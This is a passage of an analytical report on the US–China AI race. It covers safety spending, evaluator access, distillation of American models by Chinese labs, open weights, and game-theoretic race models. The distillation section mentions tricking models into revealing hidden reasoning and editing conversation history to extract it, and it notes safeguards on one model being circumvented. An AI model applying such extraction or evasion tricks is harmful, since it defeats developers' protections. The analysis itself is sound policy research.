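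Grades from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, suggest that nationality explains only part of the difference. In December 2025 it gave the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai a D for safety practices and Alibaba, also Chinese, a D−, but the American companies Meta and xAI also got a D. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best grade, a C+.

American and Chinese developers differ more clearly in the access they give outsiders. The four participants in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial assessment of AI agents used inside companies, were all American. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. No Chinese developer is known to have given a foreign evaluator anything similar.

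Open weights partly make up for this. By Jernite and colleagues' count, 15 Chinese organisations have published an original model with at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025, compared with 4 American ones. Anyone can test those models without the developer's permission. CAISI and AISI do, so American and British taxpayers pay for some of the testing of Chinese models. But these tests come after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights, and they do not show what happened during training. Chinese developers clearly disclose less than Anthropic or OpenAI. They probably spend less on safety too, but no published budget confirms this.

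### Why rivals benefit without paying

Unlike a capability discovery, which is worth most to a developer when its rivals don't have it, a safety discovery does the most good when everyone uses it. Published safety research is close to what economists call a public good, because people who did not pay for it can use it too. If a catastrophe would hurt three laboratories equally, each gets only a third of the laboratories' total benefit from its own safety work. It therefore has a financial reason to fund a project only if that total is more than three times the cost, and it leaves harm to everyone else out of the calculation.

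Alignment research can spread far beyond the institution that produced it. Meta used Direct Preference Optimization, a method from Stanford University for training models on people's preferences, for Llama 3, and Alibaba used it for Qwen2. Jernite and colleagues count it among the field-defining alignment methods that came from outside the largest companies.

Developers may also withhold safety evidence because it would help rivals build stronger models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders therefore cannot check much of the evidence for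 an important safety finding.

Capability research continues while evaluators work. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic made as much progress during the eleven-week assessment as it would have made in about five months at its old pace. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one, so the figure could be from three to eight months.

Safety work sometimes pays for itself. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, which they can use to debug training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and repeats a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example of a product that few people would buy unless it were safe. A company will also pay more for an AI agent that does not delete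 the company's files, but it has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop someone else from using the same model to attack a stranger.

### When dearer compute makes AI safer

Governments can influence safety spending by changing the price of compute. In Jensen and colleagues' model, each competitor buys compute and splits it between performance and safety:

- performance *p* = *B* × (performance compute)^β
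- safety *s* = *A* × (safety compute)^α ÷ *p*^θ

*A* and *B* measure how productive the competitor is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. θ matters most. It measures how much harder it is to make a stronger system safe, so a high θ means a heavy safety tax. A competitor's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The odds that it avoids a disaster are *s*, so *s* = 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case everyone suffers a loss.

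The researchers computed the point at which neither of two competitors would gain by changing its spending, and then varied the prices:

| Policy | When it makes disaster less likely | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Dearer compute for both | θ is greater than α/β | The competitors are identical |
| Very cheap compute for one | Always, if the subsidy is large enough | Disaster is costly to the competitors, and the prize does not grow with performance |
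| Subsidy for the stronger competitor instead of the weaker | θ is high enough | Either competitor can cause a disaster |
| The same subsidy | θ is above −1 | Only the winner can cause a disaster |
| Subsidy for the more careful competitor instead of the less careful | They disagree strongly enough about how hard safety is | Only the winner can cause a disaster |

More expensive compute can reduce the risk of disaster. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold for θ is 1, and a competitor with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster halves all its compute. If θ is 1.5, that chance rises to about 83%, because the weaker system is much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, it falls to 77%, because the lost safety research matters more than the system being easier to make safe.

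A very large subsidy improves safety because the rival can no longer compete, so the subsidised developer can spend on safety without fear of losing. A smaller subsidy can backfire by intensifying the race. When θ is high, helping the stronger competitor is better than helping the weaker one, because a bigger lead reduces the pressure on the leader. But in the researchers' example, where the stronger competitor is twice as productive and the subsidy halves the price of compute, giving no subsidy is safest at the highest values of θ.

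The result about careful competitors is easily reversed. If "careful" means believing that safety is hard to achieve, and the two developers disagree only moderately about this, helping the less careful one can be safer. The same is often true if "careful" means expecting a disaster to be worse. Subsidizing the careful developer pushes its rival to cut corners, while subsidizing the rival leads the careful developer to cut fewer corners.

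All these results come from computing many cases, not from a mathematical proof. The model also assumes that compute is the only input, that both sides choose once and at the same time, and that they know each other's position. Real laboratories adjust their choices over time and hide much of what they have.

US export controls raise the price of compute for China but not for the US. In an example where only one competitor's price changes, raising it makes disaster less likely over part of the price range, unless θ is low. Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. Anthropic's filters became cheaper as its models became stronger, which weakly suggests that θ is low for protection against misuse. No comparable figures exist for the cost of keeping a much more capable model under control, so the theoretical model cannot yet be used to determine whether raising chip prices for China makes AI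 safer.

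## How followers learn from leaders

Capability research, like safety research, reaches rivals who did not pay for it, although developers try much harder to keep it to themselves. It travels through five main channels:

| Channel | What passes across | What the follower saves | What it still has to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Methods and results | Many failed experiments | Details the paper leaves out |
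| Open weights | A finished model | The most expensive stage of training | Abilities newer than the model |
| Distillation | A model's answers and reasoning | Training data, some compute | Its own training by trial and error |
| Moving staff | Unwritten know-how | Time on dead ends | Chips and a team to use it |
| Knowing that a thing works | Only the fact that it works | The risk of betting on a bad idea | The method |

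### Papers, people and proof that something works

OpenAI revealed little about how it trained o1, its first reasoning model, but several laboratories had their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares such cases to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory shows that something is possible, others put effort into repeating it. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is mostly a guess. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

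Followers still need to run many experiments of their own. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs.

Researchers who change employers know which ideas failed, and papers rarely report those failures. Some also take documents. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Legal job changes probably favour the United States. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

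Open weights save a follower the most because it can start from a finished model and train it further. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) presents a scenario, not a measurement, in which reaching the previous frontier this way costs tens of millions of dollars, about a fortieth of the cost of a new frontier model.

Leaders can use papers and open weights too. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American lab Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its model Inkling. It could not have used GPT or Claude this way without breaking their terms of use.

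### Distillation step by step

Distillation, in which a stronger "teacher" model supplies training material for a "student", usually goes as follows:

1. The developer collects prompts, such as difficult programming tasks. A typical set has about a million.
2. It sends them to the teacher and records the answers, if possible with the reasoning that led to them. American companies mostly hide the full reasoning, so the developer has to trick the model into revealing it.
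3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code or having another model grade it.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining text, one token after another. This is supervised fine-tuning.
5. The student then attempts many tasks itself and learns from rewards for good results. This is reinforcement learning, and it needs the student's own attempts, so the teacher's answers cannot replace them.

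In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert says that finding good prompts is often the hardest part of distillation and that most of the work comes after the fine-tuning. Lambert builds open models, so he knows the process well but also has an interest in defending such models.

In its original, more exact sense, distillation trains a student model to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal those probabilities, but anyone with a model's weights can calculate them. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes small models distilled from a larger one by the same developers. The four-billion-parameter version took 2 × 10²² training operations, a fifth of what a comparable three-billion-parameter model took without distillation.

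Written reasoning can teach a student model much more than answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this with a three-billion-parameter Llama model. After training on questions and answers, the student solved 3% of the school word problems in GSM8K. After training on reasoning from GPT, Claude or Gemini, it solved 52% to 55%. On the harder MATH test, reasoning raised its score only from 11% to between 12% and 16%, so the student probably learned to write out steps it could almost do already.

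Smaller student models also retain less of the teacher model's knowledge. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into other models, the one with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on graduate-level science questions and the one with 1.5 billion scored 34%, compared with 72% for R1.

The data cost very little. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, which would cost $60,000 at an assumed price of $15 per million tokens. Distillation also lets a laboratory that can't buy enough chips use someone else's. Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that getting around a ban on using a model is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors.

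### The accusation of September 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, notes that nobody has independently verified these counts.

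The US government made a broader accusation in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) names those four companies plus StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They consider distillation "not merely a supplement" to these companies' AI development but the core of it. They describe a grey market of "transfer stations", which pass requests on to American companies and conceal their origin. They say the companies also shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and switched routes automatically when one was blocked.

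Some details of the accusation are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out in the second half of 2025, so only later versions of V3 and R1 could have learned from them. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on "significant" data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 had been available for only three days before July, the month Moonshot released K3, which supports Lambert's view that it probably had no effect on K3.

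China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called distillation a common practice, said that American companies had distilled many Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson, who had not read the American reports, attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026).

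Distillation itself is legal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to train competitors, but those restrictions are contractual, and an American company would struggle to enforce them against a laboratory in Beijing that signed up through a false account. US officials told Chinese regulators in July that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft. The regulators said they were open to acting against such theft but promised nothing specific, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation.

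American law has not yet changed in response to the accusation. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had neither put the companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, nor adopted a comprehensive policy on distillation. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes one proposal in Congress. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging lawmakers to pass another, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

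### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, also thinks Chinese progress would not slow much without distillation.

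The number of exchanges varies too widely between companies to settle this. Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, many times the 20 billion in the fine-tuning set of Olmo 3, an open model he worked on. That is enough to improve a model noticeably, but DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would hardly affect a large model.

The timing also counts against distillation as the main cause. By SCSP's rough reading of Epoch AI's data, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 ECI points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. Going by the agencies' dates, most of the narrowing happened before the campaigns began or just after. But undetected copying may have started earlier, and without copying the gap might have grown more after January 2025.

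American companies' recent crackdown on distillation is a better test, because it takes the method away from laboratories that used it. A person familiar with the matter said in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that better safeguards were part of the reason Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5. Z.ai had still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, which suggests a delay of weeks. The new limits on renting chips abroad could push the release into 2027, and Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. These accounts are anonymous and come from companies that could gain by complaining, but they suggest that chips matter more than distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall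 behind*, estimates that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months with both restrictions in place.

Distillation probably helps most when a follower enters a new field. Lambert's example is a difficult physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead, and a follower could use their answers to get started. Once the follower has its own tasks and reinforcement learning, those answers add less. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts that blocking distillation completely would cause only a temporary setback, mostly for independent laboratories, since large technology companies have plenty of data from their own products.

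### Why Chinese developers publish weights

A developer that publishes its weights lets other companies sell the model. A developer short of chips gives up less by doing this than it seems. DeepSeek disclosed in early 2025 that it was using about 1,800 Nvidia H800s to process 776 billion tokens a day for its users. At that rate, the American hosting company Fireworks would need about 94,000 such chips for its 40 trillion tokens a day, more than the Horinger data centre has in H100-equivalents. This estimate is crude, because today's models are larger, today's chips are faster, and Fireworks also runs non-Chinese models. Even so, Chinese developers could not easily serve that many foreign users themselves.

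Open weights also make Chinese models easier to sell abroad. A customer who would not send company data to a server in China can run the model on its own computers and pay less. In AISI's simulated cyberattack, GLM-5.2 cost about half as much as Claude Opus 4.5. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, though much of that use is hard to track. Chinese models are also among the most popular on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. Epoch AI warns that their popularity there overstates their share of overall use, because most Claude users access Claude elsewhere.

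Domestic competition also pushes Chinese laboratories to release their weights, because it is hard to charge for a closed model when a rival offers a good one for free. After DeepSeek published R1, several other Chinese laboratories released weights too, and Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek.

Some developers now want a share of what the hosting companies earn. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the conditions in recent licences. DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 allow almost any use, but Kimi K3 requires hosting companies with revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement. GLM-5.3 requires a security review for companies above $10 billion. Alibaba has been moving towards closed releases.

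The House committee sees the release of weights as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and the new fees as the next stage of that strategy. The Chinese state does support these companies, but they would have enough commercial reason to do both without a plan from Beijing. Meta published weights for years in the hope that outside developers would improve its models, and it has also wavered between open and closed releases.

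### What secrecy costs the leader

A leader can make distillation harder without withdrawing its models. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from the start, and Google showed Gemini's at first but later hid it. Anthropic now stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract reasoning, as Zhou describes. The security agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, which could give worse answers to honest customers who are wrongly suspected.

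These defences work only as well as those of the least protected company. The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that Chinese developers turned to Gemini after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their controls.

Keeping a model entirely internal denies followers its outputs but loses the developer revenue. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August 2026. If holding back its newest model cost the company a tenth of its sales for 30 days, it would lose about $530 million, and customers might switch permanently to a competitor. Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will soon stop selling access to its models.

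By keeping a model secret, the company would also lose outside testing. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that weeks of testing before the launch had missed. Academics also lose research material, since some early work on reasoning models relied on the reasoning that Gemini used to display. The company can still use a secret model to train its own cheaper ones, so it keeps part of the benefit while followers have a weaker model to learn from.

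### Approaching and overtaking

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A tenfold gap means a lag of 30 months by the compute-only formula, with compute growing 2.5-fold a year. If distillation cut a follower's compute needs to a third, the lag would fall to 16 months. All channels together would have to cut those needs by a factor of five to eight to bring the lag down to the measured three to eight months. Epoch AI thinks distillation alone can cut compute needs several-fold but probably not tenfold, so the channels can plausibly explain how Chinese laboratories stay close.

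Copying also takes time, because even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would have to train its own. That might take three months, during which the leader would keep working. Even if the time open models need to catch up keeps halving from one era to the next, the halving would not put them ahead of the leader.

A student model can occasionally outperform its teacher. In 2024 Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet overtook the larger Opus, and Lambert attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus. A follower could also combine the strengths of several teachers and add its own reinforcement learning. This might let it lead on a benchmark or in a product category, as Kimi K3 did in front-end coding. To overtake the leader in every area, it would need discoveries the leader lacks or compute comparable to the leader's.

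Copying helps a follower make such discoveries, because using fewer chips on solved problems leaves more for unsolved ones. But leaders still have more chips for unsolved problems, and they can use more copies of better models in their research. Epoch AI expects this advantage to grow in the next few years, which could widen the gap between leaders and followers even if the ratio of their compute stays the same.

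## How being ahead or behind changes risk-taking

A wider gap could make either the leader or the follower more careful or more reckless. Researchers study this with race models, in which competitors give up safety for speed to build a dangerous technology first. In these models, enmity is how bad a rival's victory is for the loser. At an enmity of 0, a competitor does not mind who wins, while at 1, losing to a rival who builds the technology safely is as bad for the competitor as a disaster that hurts everyone.

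### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest models of an AI race. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so extra safety lowers the score. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

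Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. It compares two options:

- Overtaking the leader is worth about *s* − Δ, the chance that its own riskier AI works safely.
- Accepting defeat is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI works safely times the value of a rival's success.

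The follower does better by overtaking when *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore lowers its safety to Δ/*e*, where the follower no longer gains by overtaking, and has no reason to go lower. If Δ/*e* is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

A lead of 0.1 means that the leader can be 10 percentage points safer than the follower and still tie. At an enmity of 0.5, this small lead gives a safety level of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. A lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8 and a 20% chance of disaster. Other combinations give these chances:

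| Leader's lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

The follower never wins this race, but its threat to cut corners makes the leader cut them too. The leader cuts more corners when there are more teams, because the runner-up is usually closer behind. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 42% with two teams and 67% with five.

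### What rivals know about each other

The same model gives an odd result about information. For two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

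The race is safest when teams do not know where they stand, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would decide it. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When both teams know everything, the leader takes risks if the follower is close. Openness can therefore be more dangerous than secrecy (first column) or less (second column).

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that this danger of openness largely depends on how decisive the race is. In Armstrong's model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead let luck affect the outcome. In their 2022 draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a team with a score advantage of *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*mk*)), where *m* measures decisiveness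 and e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718). With an advantage of 0.1, a team wins 62% of the time at *m* = 5, 73% at *m* = 10 and over 99% at *m* = 50.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change the result. When luck matters more, public information becomes safer than private information. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less hard, and this outweighs the extra risks taken by teams that learn they are close. In the draft's worked example, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is above about 6.

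How reliably an advantage in compute wins the AI race depends on how laboratories make progress. If the next breakthrough mostly requires more chips, the side with more compute can be fairly sure of getting there first. Luck matters more if the breakthrough requires a new idea. China's models are much closer to American ones than its share of compute would suggest, so compute alone does not yet decide the race.

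Emery-Xu and colleagues also allow for a disaster caused by the loser's AI, whereas Armstrong's model counts only the winner's. This makes the race riskier, because losers tend to have cut more corners and each side is tempted to rely on the other's precautions. Their assumption fits open-weight models better than Armstrong's. GLM-5.3, for example, was not the most capable model in the world, but attackers can use it while American developers are restricting stronger ones.

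Secrecy looks worse when competitors can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. The risk of disaster begins when the stronger firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. Each firm might hold back if it expects the other to do the same. But if firms can hide their internal models for a while, a firm that speeds up gains a larger lead before its rival notices, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

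The two results about secrecy are compatible. Knowing a rival's position can start a sprint between competitors who choose once, but it lets competitors who choose repeatedly check that nobody is sprinting. AI developers choose repeatedly, so the second result is probably more relevant. They also have only partial knowledge of each other's internal models.

### When a follower gambles

In Armstrong's model, a small lead is always the most dangerous kind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, that a tie can be safer than a gap.

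The model has three levels of knowledge, and each side moves up by chance over time. A side that reaches the third level can deploy the technology safely and win. Before that, it can wait or deploy the strongest version it knows how to build. At the second level, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The strongest version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both sides.

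A simplified calculation shows why a follower might gamble. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits. Deploying now wins with probability *p* and causes a disaster with probability *d*. A win saves the follower a loss of *e*. A disaster costs it 1, but it would have lost *e* anyway, so the extra cost is 1 − *e*. It gains by gambling when *ep* is greater than (1 − *e*)*d*. With a 10% risk of disaster, the required enmity depends on its chance of winning:

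| Chance of winning by deploying now | Enmity above which the follower gambles |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.91 |

In the full model, the follower can also catch up by waiting, which makes it more patient, and the leader can respond. The result still depends on how hostile and how capable the follower is. The follower waits if it is only moderately hostile, or if it is so far behind that its technology would probably fail. If it is both hostile and capable, it cuts corners. The leader may then deploy early too, partly to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

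Catching up therefore has opposite effects on these followers. The weak or moderately hostile one becomes dangerous as it draws level because it now has a chance of winning, while the hostile and capable one becomes safer because it now knows enough to get the same performance at less risk. Stafford and colleagues compare the second case to a race in which runners far behind give up and those level with the leader can win honestly, but a runner slightly behind can win only by taking a short cut.

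In Armstrong's model, the follower never gambles, because the leader knows exactly how far to lower its safety to make overtaking pointless. In Stafford's model, a weaker technology can win by luck, and a less knowledgeable side is more dangerous when it uses the best technology it has. Stafford's model seems closer to AI, since a follower can release a powerful model with weak safeguards without first overtaking anyone.

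Better safety technology can also make a race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues give an example with an enmity of 0.3. If the strongest version carries a risk of disaster above about 20%, both sides hold back while one is ahead, and if they draw level they deploy only the weaker version. Between about 17% and 20%, the follower still waits, but both deploy the strongest version once they are tied. Below about 17%, both deploy it at every stage. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% therefore makes each deployment safer but increases the chance that the race ends in disaster. Further improvements reduce the total risk, because both sides already deploy the strongest version at every stage and cannot become less cautious.

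This effect, called risk compensation, is weaker between bitter enemies, who would deploy the dangerous version anyway. Anthropic's June releases show the first half of the mechanism, because Fable 5's safeguards made it acceptable to release that model much more widely than Mythos 5. It is unknown whether the public ended up at greater risk than if Anthropic had held back both models.

### An experiment with people

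Real people may not behave like the competitors in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this online with paid participants, 338 of whom are in the main regressions. Each played one of two companies racing to develop a technology. In every round, a player chose a safe move of 1 step or an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which also paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who went further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

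Players who won or tied could lose all their earnings from the game if they had made unsafe moves, but losers faced no such risk. The probability of losing them was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who had made only unsafe moves, and half that for a player who had made half as many.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected fewer unsafe moves with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but after the first round, players in both groups chose the unsafe move 56% of the time. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe moves, but it did not. A group with a maximum risk of 10%, which they added later, made unsafe moves 64% of the time. That difference is weak evidence about the effect of maximum risk, because the researchers ran the groups on different dates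 and the 10% group had a much larger share of South Africans than the 60% group.

The payoffs help explain why a 90% risk deterred so few people. In a nine-round game in that group, two players who always moved safely earned 59 units each, and two who always moved unsafely could expect about 7. But one unsafe move against a player who was always safe won the whole prize, with only a 10% risk of losing it, and raised expected earnings from 59 to about 99. A lead of half a step was enough to win, which made the race as decisive as Armstrong's.

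Exploratory analyses, which the researchers had not preregistered, suggest that players reacted to each other, most clearly by imitation. The odds that a player chose the unsafe move roughly doubled after an opponent had chosen it. In the preregistered type of regression, this result was slightly short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level (*p* = 0.057).

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just moved safely, those further behind were more likely to make an unsafe move, but this effect was significant in only one of the two full versions of the main regression (*p* = 0.048 and 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect was reversed, with players further ahead more likely to make another. In the preregistered type of regression, the effect of race position was just short of significance (*p* = 0.064).

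The experiment supports the modest conclusion that people copy a rival's risky behaviour even when both would earn far more by staying cautious. It provides little evidence about enmity, because a player lost nothing extra when the rival won, and none about shared disasters, because only the winner could suffer a setback. Governments and companies also have advisers and decide more slowly than participants playing for £2.

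### A few months between hostile powers

To apply Armstrong's model to China's lag of three to eight months, it helps to measure safety in time. Suppose that making a system completely safe would delay it by *T* months. A lead of *L* months is then worth *L*/*T*, and the leader's safety level is *L*/(*Te*). With a hostile rival at an enmity of 0.8, the chance of disaster would be:

| Delay needed for complete safety | 3-month lead | 8-month lead |
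|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 38% | 0% |
| 12 months | 69% | 17% |
| 24 months | 84% | 58% |

These figures are not forecasts, because nobody has measured *T* or the enmity between the United States and China, and the model assumes that an AI built without any precautions is certain to cause a disaster. But the table shows that the same lead can be ample or nearly useless, depending on how long safety work takes. The uncertainty about the size of the lead is also large enough to change the answer.

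If a leader uses its lead to stop development, the follower will take longer to catch up than its current lag suggests, because it will have less and less left to copy.

In Stafford's model, a follower a few months behind could well be dangerous. At an enmity of 0.8, the simplified calculation implies that the follower should accept a 10% risk of disaster if doing so gives it more than a 2.5% chance of winning. The threshold is higher for a follower that can catch up by waiting, and Chinese laboratories have repeatedly come close to the frontier.

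*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to pause or race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of catastrophe, meaning that it loses control of its AI. If the states are level and the winner takes everything, the formulas give each a reason to pause if the other does, once a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. This assumes fairly little uncertainty about who would win. If one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, it would join such a pause however small the harm from a catastrophe, but the state behind would do so only if that harm were at least 3.6 times the value of a safe win.

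*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. If a catastrophe would hurt everyone equally and the winner gets nearly all the benefit, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision to deploy, because each side faces the same loss whoever deploys. This assumes that the rival would deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, so holding back would give up the benefit without making a catastrophe less likely. In most of the other models, a more careful winner would be safer, so the size of the catastrophe matters.

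For a leader a few months ahead of a hostile follower, the models compare as follows:

| Model | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Cuts safety, but less if its lead is longer | Loses, but its threat keeps the leader's safety low |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Cuts less if luck matters more | Sometimes wins with a riskier system |
| Stafford and colleagues | Waits, or deploys early to end the race | Gambles if its technology might win |
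| Fudenberg and Koh | Races if the risk of disaster is low, may slow down if it is high | Races until it catches up |
| Roussel and colleagues | Pauses if a catastrophe would be bad enough | Keeps racing unless it would be much worse |

In most of these models, the follower is at least as reckless as the leader. Recent behaviour fits this only in part. Chinese laboratories kept releasing AI models while some American laboratories slowed down, but Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3. Competition at home would also push Chinese laboratories to release quickly even if they were not behind.

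Models differ on whether the United States makes the race safer by widening its lead, for example with export controls. In Armstrong's model, a wider lead does make the race safer. In Stafford's, pushing a capable rival so far behind that it gives up reduces the risk of disaster, but pushing an evenly matched rival slightly behind can increase it. Similarly, a very large advantage from compute subsidies eases the race, while a small one can intensify it. Reducing enmity is the safer option because it never increases the risk of disaster in the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu or Stafford.

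### Where real states differ

Most of these models assume a single prize and end when somebody wins. But AI developers release new systems every few months, and the loser of one round can compete in the next, so a follower has less reason to gamble everything now. The single-prize assumption would become more realistic if AI greatly accelerated AI research, because a small lead could then grow until nobody could close it. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier is some evidence of such acceleration, but a doubling is not enough to make a lead permanent.

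Neither the United States nor China acts as a single player in AI. Several companies compete in each country, governments can overrule them, and American presidents face elections every four years. An American laboratory's closest rival may be another American laboratory, so it may have only weeks to spend on safety before losing its lead, even if the country is months ahead. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, consider firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work. Dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number of competitors, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

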